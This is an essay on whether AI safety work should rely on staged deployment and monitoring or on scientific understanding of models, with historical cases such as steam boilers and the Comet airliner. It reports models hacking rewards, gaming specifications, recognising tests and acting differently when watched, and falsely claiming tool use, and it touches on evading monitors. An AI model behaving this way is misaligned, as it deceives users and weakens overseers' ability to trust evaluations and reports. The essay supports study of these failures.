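# Should AI safety work focus on deployment and use, or on scientific understanding of models?

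## What the question asks

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Much of it now concerns large language models, which are programs that take in and produce text and can also write software, search the web and operate other programs. Developers can find out whether such a model is safe by deploying it in stages, watching what happens and correcting what goes wrong. They can also study it through experiments, theory and inspection of its internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does. Hardly anyone proposes doing only one of these, but people disagree about which should get most of the effort and how widely a model may be deployed before anyone can explain its behavior.

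### How a language model comes to behave as it does

An ordinary program follows instructions that a person wrote. If payroll software deducts the wrong tax, a programmer can find the faulty line and change it. A language model is a neural network and has no such line. It consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how the weights get their values. The network processes examples, and whenever it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. People choose the examples and the goal, but nobody chooses the individual weights or decides in advance which patterns they will encode.

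Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model a broad knowledge of language and the world. Post-training then shapes it into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which they score its outputs and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect what human raters prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right. Either way, training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which is sometimes behaviour the designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model may learn to make the tests pass without solving the problem. Reward hacking is one form of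 misalignment, the general word for behaviour or aims that depart from what a model's developers or users intend.

The developer builds a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and other software to models of that kind. Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or behaviour before it goes into use. Some of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

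The next stage is deployment, which may be internal (the developer's own staff use the model, for instance to write the company's code) or external (customers or the public use it). Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know particularly little about internal deployment. The developer can then carry out post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and checking evidence of how the model behaves and how people use it. This evidence comes mainly from production traffic, the real requests and responses that pass through a deployed model. The findings inform further training, so the stages overlap a good deal.

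### Why a good test result may not carry over

A model that does well on tidy exam questions in English may do worse with a half-finished spreadsheet and a question in Welsh. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which evidence about a model was gathered and those in which the model is used. It can also arise after release, as people discover what a model can do and change how they use it.

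Another weakness of tests is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every kind of conventional test, the model labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the transcripts from real use. The giveaways were mostly crude, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

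A model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the team also looked for cases where the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted in its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of production traffic. The problem doesn't seem to be temporary or limited to one model. OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen increased over some of the RL training that makes models more capable, both in o3 and in its newer models.

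### Deployment work, scientific work and the ground between

Deployment work is everything a developer does to learn from a model in use and to keep that use safe. In iterative deployment, the developer might release the model to a few testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone, using what it observes at each step to decide and improve the next. The developer monitors the model throughout and responds to incidents, sometimes by withdrawing the model for a while. It also adds product safeguards, such as a filter on harmful replies or a rule that the model must ask before it deletes a file.

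OpenAI gives the example of a model built for long-running tasks. After several incidents, the company paused internal deployment, turned the failures it had observed into new adversarial tests, and rebuilt its safeguards. OpenAI reports that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. This process doesn't require knowing why the model did what it did, though it leaves room to investigate.

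Scientific work aims to understand why a model behaves as it does well enough to predict its behavior in conditions not yet observed. An account that fits everything the model has done so far but supports no predictions would not count as scientific understanding.

One way to get such knowledge is through controlled experiments, which change one factor and hold the rest constant. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) is an example. Specification gaming, which is closely related to reward hacking, means exploiting a gap between a task's literal instructions and what its author wanted. The study found it in every frontier model tested, which developers might also have learned by monitoring production traffic. It also found that RL training for reasoning substantially raises the rate of gaming. Developers can use this result before they build the next model,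 because it suggests that more of this training will increase gaming unless they intervene.

Theory starts from general assumptions about training and goals and draws conclusions about what models will tend to do. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and try to work out what they represent. For example, they might check whether some pattern of activations appears whenever the model is about to say something that contradicts its earlier reasoning.

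Pre-deployment evaluation does not belong wholly to either side. It happens before release and under the developer's control, like an experiment, but developers often use it to answer a deployment question (how frequently will this model misbehave, and may we ship it?), and they can do so from a score without knowing why the model misbehaves. The method that Williams and colleagues tested is an example. They take real conversations with an older model, delete its last reply, have the new model write that reply instead, and count the misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, they run the same count on real traffic and compare. The method does not explain the misbehaviour it forecasts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents it as a complement to adversarial tests, since in these experiments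 it could not measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

Williams and colleagues suggest that predicting behaviour before deployment is a natural benchmark for understanding. Understanding a model does seem to require being able to predict its behaviour, but developers can also make predictions without understanding the model, simply by assuming that next month's conversations will resemble last month's. They would need to know the cause of the behaviour to tell when to stop trusting the forecast. An evaluation used for such forecasts can still become scientific work if researchers run it on two versions of a model that differ in a single respect.

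### A chatbot that claims to have searched the web

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which trains are running today. The chatbot gives a timetable and says it searched the web, but it ran no search. Models make many false statements. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, a failure called hallucination, and recommends tools such as web search for getting verifiable answers. A false claim to have searched is worse than an ordinary error because it removes the user's reason to check.

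Real systems do very similar things. Williams and colleagues track misbehaviours that include "lying about tools", in which a model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. They also track "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 replies.

A developer can use a usage log to find replies in which a model falsely claims to have run a search. The log contains the user's message, any tool calls the model made, and the reply. The developer can collect the replies that mention a search and remove those with a search on record, which leaves the false claims. The developer can then count how often the behaviour occurs and compare model versions, weeks and topics. A immediate remedy is also possible, since the developer can block any reply that mentions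 a search when none took place.

People without the log can only guess why the system answered as it did. In the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute at Columbia University, report that two days after the US attack on Caracas they asked ChatGPT a question that the magazine *Wired* had also asked it. ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. The researchers reasoned that if out-of-date training data were the limiting factor, the answers would be out of date every time. They concluded that the system is inconsistent about when it searches. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't explain what determines whether the system searches.

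The developer's log has much the same gap. RL training may have rewarded replies that looked well researched. The search tool may have failed, and the model's instructions gave it no way to say so. Or the software around the model may have stopped the search before it could run. The log might show the same false sentence in all three cases, but each would need a different fix and lead to a different forecast. If training is the cause, the developer should expect similar claims about other tools, which a filter for the word "searched" will miss. If tool failure is the cause, the claims should become more common whenever the search service goes down.

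Experiments can distinguish between some of these. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools and found that they reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. Much of what looked like dishonesty was a fault in the surrounding software. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the episode, so the request never ran. One open model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs under this software and in 93.5% under a different interface. The models are now old, and the preprint's single author warns that the rates apply to models in this particular set-up. The percentages are therefore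 less likely to hold elsewhere than the finding that software can make a model look dishonest.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) isolates another cause of the same symptom. The model makes a proper request that reaches the tool, but the tool returns nothing usable. The experimenters compared prompts that differed only in their instruction about tools. Defences worked when they named something the model could do instead of answering, whether or not they removed the order to rely on the tool's output. A developer who had read only Gurram would repair the software and leave this fault in place. Calculator hacking fits neither account, because the tool does run, but not for the purpose the user is led to imagine.

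Conversely, knowing why a failure happens doesn't show how often it happens. We may know that a failed search can lead a model to invent a timetable, but to find out how many people received an invented timetable last Tuesday, somebody has to count them.

### Three claims that get run together

Arguments for putting deployment first often shift between claims of very different strength. The strongest claim is that safety does not require understanding, so the chatbot's developer can watch the log and block the false claims without ever learning where they came from. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* takes a more moderate position. It favours learning from iterative deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", but also calls for measurement and laboratory tests. Defending the strongest claim would require showing that failures appear while they are still small, and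 that repairs hold when the model or its users change. It is therefore relevant whether people made other technologies safe before they could explain them. Failures before any public release and irreversible harm also matter, because watching and correcting works only when there is a chance to correct.

A more modest position is that use teaches more than study per unit of effort, whether measured in researchers' time, money or computing power. Someone can hold this and still think that understanding will be indispensable in the end. The answer probably depends on what one wants to learn. If a fault turns up in 35 replies out of 100,000, few methods would find it more easily than checking logs. For a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, Williams and colleagues concede that even a simulation of a million conversations would be unlikely to contain it. A targeted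 experiment may find it with less effort. Testing the claim requires comparing what monitoring has caught with what experiments and interpretability have caught, and how much effort each took. It also matters how developers currently divide their effort, because additional work may be most useful in the area that has received the least.

Another claim is that the scientific study of models should be judged by what it changes in practice. This sets a standard without predicting whether the research will meet it, so a career interpretability researcher could accept it. In the chatbot's case, Gurram's explanation would meet the standard if it led a developer to change the interface and the false claims became rarer. It is hard to decide when to judge, because a finding that changes no product this year may later be used in a monitor. The relevant evidence is cases in which an experiment or an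 examination of a model's internals changed a training run, a safeguard or a release decision.

When people slide between the two, they usually go from the standard to the bold claim. They observe, perhaps correctly, that a line of research has not yet changed any product, and conclude that developers can do without understanding. The observation counts against that line of research, but it doesn't show whether the developer who blocked the word "searched" has fixed anything.

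## The case for learning safety from use

Developers learn very little from the log if they only block the word "searched". The serious case for putting deployment first requires them to learn more than that, and it starts from a view of how AI progress happens. OpenAI described that view in its statement on safety, published by early March 2025. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any mental work at least as well as a person, to arrive in one jump. If that were right, today's models would be far weaker than AGI and would teach us little about it. Developers could only practice for it by treating each new model as more dangerous than it looks.

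OpenAI now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the one before. If so, the current system is the best evidence about the next, and a developer that keeps it in the laboratory gives up information. OpenAI therefore prefers iterative deployment to "just theoretical principles". It also says that releasing models in steps gives society time to adapt and lets people use the technology. Those would be reasons to release models even if nobody learned anything about safety by doing so.

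But in the same statement, OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models, or from other ways of training, "useful but not definitive" for future systems. The company was changing its own way of training at the time. It had begun to build models that use a long chain of thought, and it planned to learn from real-world use how to make them safe. So it could not assume that what it had learned from older chatbots still held.

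### Patel on aircraft, Sutskever on seeing AI

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised a broader version of the argument when he interviewed Ilya Sutskever in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, left in 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI had planned to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, without selling weaker products along the way. Patel asked why that would be better than letting the public get used to weaker systems first.

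Patel's own reason for thinking it would be worse was that he could not name another field of engineering in which people made the product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find. He attributed both mostly to deployment, in which people used the systems, noticed the failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different. He added that nobody knows how people will interact with such a system, so gradual access would spread out its effects.

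Few people who study AI safety rely on thinking alone, which is the alternative to deployment in Patel's comparison. They run experiments on models, as aircraft engineers ran tests on the ground. Even if Patel is right about what made flying safer, his argument doesn't establish how much those tests contributed.

Sutskever replied that even SSI would release its system gradually, and that the only question was what to release first. He didn't take up the examples of aircraft and Linux. He expects a superintelligence to resemble a gifted fifteen-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, so deployment would include a period of trial and error. He was describing how the AI would learn. Developers might learn about safety at the same time, but he didn't claim that in his reply, so it would be a mistake to credit this argument to him.

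Later in the interview, Sutskever said he now places more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", because people can't imagine powerful AI from a description. He compares it to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail. He says most people who work on AI can't imagine it either, so somebody has to show it to them. He predicts that once AI starts to feel powerful, companies will become much more paranoid about safety, competitors will cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want something done.

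This argument depends on people changing their minds, so it would hold even if deployment never exposed a fault. Familiarity would undermine it, though. Sutskever himself remarks, about the enormous sums going into AI, that "we get used to things pretty fast". People who meet slightly stronger systems every few months might get used to those too, and never become alarmed as he expects.

In any case, Sutskever's views do little to support Patel's argument. He thinks that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out", that nobody yet knows how to build the system that matters, and that much depends on understanding why models generalise so much worse than people. If he is right about the methods, lessons from today's deployed models may not apply to that system.

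### Harm that depends on who uses the model, where and for what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have a similar preference, but their argument doesn't assume that progress is continuous. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether a model is safe usually depends on who is using it, in what setting and for what purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests of their own, they found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But the email itself may contain nothing malicious. It might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as an honest colleague's email would. The harm is in the web page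 behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. A developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails, including marketing emails.

The same is true of disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones. Even a model that refused every request for a falsehood could therefore give a propagandist accurate summaries of news stories, and the propagandist could add the misleading context.

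They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for instance in the scanners that email providers already run. They also think developers will find it much easier to spot misuse afterwards than to build a model that refuses at the right moments. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps at an attack that has already happened, while the model has to judge each request as it comes.

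This supports learning from use, but anyone who wants to learn from the misuse needs records from the email provider and the victim's bank as well as the developer. The provider and the bank see the attack, while the developer's log may show only an ordinary email about a deadline. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could find no reliable evidence of how well developers' monitoring worked, because developers published so little about it.

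Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is narrower than their title suggests. They apply it mainly to misuse, and say it holds less strongly for accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual abuse images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some safeguards do belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, since they say that aligning models is not useless. The objection is strongest for tendencies such as reward hacking, because a model that has learned to cheat on coding tests may keep cheating whichever customer uses it.

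Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, extends the point beyond deliberate misuse. He describes social media recommender systems that amplified polarisation by doing what their designers intended, which was to keep people engaged. It's hard to see how a test of the software alone would have revealed that. His other example is weaker. A hiring tool had learned from biased past hiring decisions to rank candidates lower if they had attended women's colleges. Terren treats this as a failure of oversight in deployment, but a tester could have found the bias before any employer bought the tool, by changing the college on an application and checking whether the score changed.

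In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through people and institutions. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and customers then have to change how they work. That would give people time to notice harms and respond. OpenAI is optimistic for a different reason, and a person could accept either reason without the other. It expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, but relies on the steps between systems being small.

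Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a 2026 sequel, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that slow adoption doesn't help much against criminals. An attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise its workflow. For misuse, they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their precedent is cybersecurity, where defenders adopted the same automated tools for finding vulnerabilities that attackers could use. They concede that the early years were painful, with fifteen-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their broader view, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it.

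### The argument in five premises

These writers have different reasons for wanting to learn from use, and none of them relies on every step below. Put together, though, their reasons make a fairly complete argument:

1. Small failures come before large ones.
2. Somebody notices the small failures.
3. Developers can correct them before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. What developers learn from one system holds for the next.
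5. Much harm arises only in context, so tests before release will miss it.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that releasing a model and correcting it is safe enough, and all four must hold. Premise 5 supports a different claim, that nothing can fully replace release. It could be true even of a harm that comes without warning and cannot be undone, so it does not show that release is safe.

Continuous progress makes it more likely that small failures will come before large ones, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes twenty steps, and a model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the whole attack in about 1% of attempts. At 99% per step, it does so in about 82%. A steady improvement in the model's skill would take the attack from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding, perhaps between one release and the next.

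Zvi Mowshowitz gives a related reason for doubt in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. As long as a person has to approve some part of a task, that person limits what the AI can do, and removing the last such check may change a great deal at once. He also expects safety methods to stop working at about the time failures become most dangerous, since greater capability would cause both. The premise would fail altogether for a model that behaved well until it was strong enough to gain from behaving badly, because it would give no early warnings to learn from.

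In the network example, the weaker model's failed attempts would still be warnings if someone noticed them. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, is optimistic about this in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). He recalls a colleague's remark that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker can get past a model's refusals by rephrasing a request until one version works, but has to escape detection on every attempt. If a monitor catches 5% of harmful requests, and each catch is independent of the others, someone who makes fifty such requests has about a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

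The independence matters because an attacker who finds a way past the monitor can use it fifty times. Problems also go unnoticed when a bad answer looks like a good one, as the invented train timetable did, or when the person harmed doesn't know that an AI was involved. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no log of what they do with it.

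**Correcting problems in time.** Nobody can recall published weights, so Mowshowitz separates open from closed iterative deployment and thinks a developer can responsibly be bolder with a model it can still switch off. Even then, the developer has to fix a problem before it does too much harm. Barak points out that aviation took fifty years to cut its fatality rate about a hundredfold, and he doesn't think we will have nearly that long with AI. A company may also not want to withdraw a product its customers depend on. Sutskever argued for staying out of the market because the "rat race" forces companies to make difficult trade-offs.

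OpenAI accepts that ordinary release may be the wrong way to learn about some models. It says that if the risks became unacceptable, it would probably test the model in secure settings. It might then limit the model to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed.

Barak thinks lessons from current models will be relevant to later ones because he assumes that later models will largely be scaled-up versions of today's. For the same reason, he thinks a safety method that shows no sign of working today probably won't work later. Both inferences could fail if developers change how they train models. OpenAI concedes this with the phrase "not definitive," and Sutskever's view that current methods will stop yielding improvements is a stronger reason to worry. Some lessons would probably survive such a change, but a developer would have trouble telling which without knowing why the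 old model behaved as it did, so the case for learning from use needs some support from scientific understanding.

Phishing and the recommender systems support the premise that much harm appears only in context. The hiring tool counts against it, as does every fault that researchers can reproduce in a laboratory. Because the premise is about much harm, not all harm, a few counterexamples don't refute it. But the more of these faults researchers can find before release, the weaker the reason for letting the public find them first.

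Whether developers can learn safety from use depends on the harm. The approach works very well when a chatbot falsely claims to have searched the web, because the failure is small and frequent, developers can find it in the logs, and fixing it a week later is soon enough. If a model gave someone real help in releasing a dangerous pathogen, the developer might find out only after people had fallen ill, when updating the model would be too late to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen and spread it, and that society can put defences at each of those steps. That is a fair reason to build the defences, but it doesn't show that a small failure would come before a serious one.

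### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI supported its statement with the example of GPT-2, a model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into non sequiturs. OpenAI feared malicious use, so it withheld the full model and its code but let a few news outlets try a demonstration. Nolan (2025) reports in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academics thought the danger was exaggerated and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model.

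In the 2025 statement, OpenAI attributes this to its old belief in a sudden jump to AGI, which led it to treat models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Mowshowitz quotes the passage with "disproportionate", which sounds more like an admission of error. OpenAI may have softened the wording, or he may have seen a different version.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and was closely involved in the release decisions, rejected this account. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so the launch "foreshadowed" iterative deployment. According to him, none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. He was more worried that the new account set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns are alarmists, and a company keeps shipping unless someone brings overwhelming evidence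 of imminent danger. He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

Brundage's account of the history seems stronger to me, since OpenAI now recommends releasing a model in steps and publishing what one learns between them. But he can't know what every colleague believed about AGI, and OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment.

Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to settle. In the same statement, OpenAI writes that the best time to act is "before risks fully materialize" and that it wants safeguards early, even against risks that are not yet causing harm, which is the opposite of waiting for overwhelming evidence. But Brundage was objecting to what the GPT-2 passage would encourage, and a company can hold a sound principle and still describe its past in a way that makes caution look foolish.

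The story relies on hindsight. Mowshowitz, who supports iterative deployment for current models, agrees that GPT-2 turned out to do no harm. But critics wanted OpenAI to release the full model immediately, when nobody knew what would happen and OpenAI could not have taken it back. If each of ten models has a one-in-ten chance of enabling serious misuse, a company that delays all ten will probably look overcautious about nine times, even though it may have been right to delay every one.

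Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, criticised the statement for a different reason. He thought OpenAI was giving up on mathematical proof that a system is safe, and found it strange to neglect any available tool. That reading is a little harsh, since OpenAI wrote "rather than *just* theoretical principles" and hopes that future AI will make formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, practical on a large scale.

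Trager's other, more damaging comment was that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. A company that makes a large change between releases learns about the new model mainly by exposing people to it.

OpenAI can answer that holding a model back for years also has risks, because the company will face a larger change when it finally releases the model and will have learned less about its users in the meantime. This is a good argument for releasing models in small steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it doesn't settle when a company should stop. Mowshowitz thinks the policy is good only if the company also uses the steps to find where it should stop. OpenAI refers readers who want its stopping rules to its Preparedness Framework, where it sets criteria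 for deployment. Whether Brundage was right to worry about the burden of proof depends more on how OpenAI applies those criteria than on how it describes the 2019 release of GPT-2.

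## How other technologies became safe

Patel argues for deployment partly from history, crediting the safety of aircraft and Linux mostly to people using them and correcting what failed. The histories of some dangerous technologies are documented well enough to check this claim. It helps to ask separately how people learned that something was wrong, how they found out why, and what made the failures stop.

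### Steam boilers

"High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", written in the early 1990s by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, and republished in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), recounts the history of steam engines. James Watt's engines ran on low-pressure steam, at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure was expected to give more power for less money, but Watt thought boilers would explode and campaigned against it. After his patent expired in 1800, other inventors built high-pressure engines, and boilers did explode, most notoriously on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

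Boiler explosions were evident without laboratory research, and engineers tried to prevent them. They fitted valves to let out steam when the pressure rose too far, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson gives two reasons. Engineers didn't understand what happened inside a boiler, so they were guessing at what a safety device had to do. They had also assumed operators would be careful, but owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding the devices.

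The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia then spent six years on experiments, helped by the US government's first grant for technological research. It published reports that exposed errors in the popular theories of why boilers exploded and gave guidelines for building safer boilers. It also asked Congress to regulate. Congress didn't pass an effective law until 1852, after further disasters. Steamboat accidents then fell, but the law didn't cover locomotives or factory boilers, and those kept exploding.

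Knowledge alone wasn't enough either. Engineers in Britain and the United States had access to the same physics, but by 1905, after Britain had enforced high standards for some decades, boiler explosions killed 14 people in a year in Britain and 383 in the United States. These figures aren't adjusted for the number of boilers, and the United States had about twice as many people, but its larger population hardly accounts for a 27-fold difference.

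According to Leveson, the steamboat law was already working before anyone understood the dynamics of steam generation, which didn't happen until well after the middle of the century. Experiments on the causes of explosions had been useful long before there was a full theory of boilers. Regulation had drawbacks too. When Britain later set strict rules for high-voltage electricity, critics blamed them for the slow spread of electric power, while many British engineers thought the reduction in fires and injuries was worth it.

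### The Comet

Patel's own example is aircraft, and the de Havilland Comet is a hard test of it. In May 1952 the Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference roughly 50% greater than usual. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), de Havilland knew it was going beyond previous experience, so it tested the cabin to twice the working pressure, when the rules required a proof test at only one and a third times. The company and the regulators believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads.

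Engineers began to doubt that belief after the Comet had entered service. So in 1953 de Havilland pressurised an already tested cabin section another 16,000 times before the metal failed at the corner of a window. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet services. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board listed the causes it could think of, with fire as the most likely, and engineers modified the aircraft "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The committee considered metal fatigue too, but mainly in the wings, because repeated pressure tests seemed to have shown that the cabin was safe. Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later another broke up near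 Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory at Farnborough, then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights. After 1,830 simulated ones, for a total of 3,060, the cabin split at the corner of a window. De Havilland had calculated an average stress around the corners, but the new measurements showed that the peak was much higher. The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, but experience suggested that the lifespans of cabins built to the same drawings could differ by a factor of nine or more. Searchers also recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft's roof with fatigue marks beside a window.

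The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the US aviation regulator, explains why the earlier test had been so reassuring. De Havilland had previously raised the pressure in the test section to twice the normal level, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No Comet in service had received that treatment, so the testers had created a distribution shift themselves. An AI developer can make a similar mistake by training a model on the tests later used to judge it. From 1956, British rules required the repeated-loading test to use a cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

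Patel can fairly point out that unusually thorough testing missed the fault and that crashes exposed it. But between January and March 1954, capable people modified the aircraft without knowing what was wrong with it, and their changes didn't help. The experiment that found the cause put no passengers at risk, and de Havilland could have run something like it before the aircraft entered service.

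People can also misread an accident. A Comet had already broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, with 43 people aboard, and an Indian court blamed a thunderstorm. The British inquiry saw no sufficient reason to doubt that finding, but the FAA groups the Calcutta aircraft with the two that failed from metal fatigue at the windows. If fatigue contributed, investigators missed a warning eight months before the Elba crash.

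### Linux and other software

Linux fits Patel's description better. When someone's computer crashes, they report it, and a programmer reproduces the crash, reads the code, finds the mistake and fixes it. With millions of users, this process exposes faults in combinations of hardware and programs that no test team would think to try. But the programmer has to understand what caused the crash before fixing it, a step that is easy to overlook because it usually requires only reading code that another person wrote. A language model has no faulty line of code to find, so its developer can collect reports of problems this way much more easily than fix them.

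Some software has to work before anyone can learn from its failures. Leveson describes a computerised system for shutting down a Canadian nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its designers kept it to about 6,000 lines of very plain code so that they could formally verify it as well as test it, and they added hardware in case the software failed. A British system for the same job had 100,000 lines, too many to check this way. Patel had difficulty naming a field where people made a product safe mostly by thinking. The Canadian system is only a partial counterexample, because its designers borrowed principles that engineers had learned from older hardware systems, and because a method that depends on such short, plain code won't transfer to a large neural network.

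The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Its designers removed the usual hardware interlocks, which physically prevent an overdose, because they trusted the software to do the same job. Leveson counts seven accidents with massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, before the company added hardware safety devices. These devices can protect a patient even if some software errors remain, provided engineers know which states of the machine are dangerous. This is encouraging for AI safeguards outside the model. However, the boiler engineers had hoped for the same protection from their valves and plugs, and they knew too little about the dangers they were guarding against.

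Leveson found a more recent version of that mistake in aircraft software. Several teams would write the same program separately, and the aircraft would act on the majority answer. The idea came from hardware, where copies of a component fail at random and so rarely fail together. Experiments cast doubt on whether separately written programs also fail independently. Anyone who multiplies the error rates of several AI monitors to estimate how often they will all fail at once is assuming the same independence.

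### The quarrel over alchemy

Machine learning researchers argued about a version of this in December 2017 at NIPS, one of their main conferences. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award for a ten-year-old paper, and Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that their field had become "alchemy". He meant that researchers were accumulating tricks that worked well but hardly anyone understood.

In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's criticism of machine learning insulting and wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory. The telescope came before optical theory, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.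 He also thought Rahimi's attitude had done damage before, when researchers neglected neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would succeed. He compared using only methods with a theory behind them to looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

Rahimi was asking for less than LeCun thought. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that the problem wasn't a lack of theory and that he wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems". *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he and Recht published after the talk, asks for "more effort in justification, not less invention". It also corrects one of the talk's examples. A change in how a program rounded numbers had stopped a colleague's network from training, and Rahimi had presented this as a sign of how fragile the methods were. Someone then found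 that the cause was an ordinary bug. The change had rounded a setting from 0.999 up to 1, which made the program divide by zero. The following year, according to the news article *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed routine checks, such as removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

LeCun's history of invention is mostly right, and it shows that people can build a steam engine without thermodynamics. Deployment raises a separate question that this history doesn't settle, which is whether they can safely put a high-pressure boiler under a deck full of passengers. LeCun complained that Rahimi was criticising Watt for not being Carnot, one of the founders of thermodynamics. But Watt, who built his engines without Carnot's theory, opposed high-pressure steam as too dangerous. Someone can agree with LeCun that researchers should try whatever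 seems to work and still think, as Watt did, that some of what works shouldn't be sold yet.

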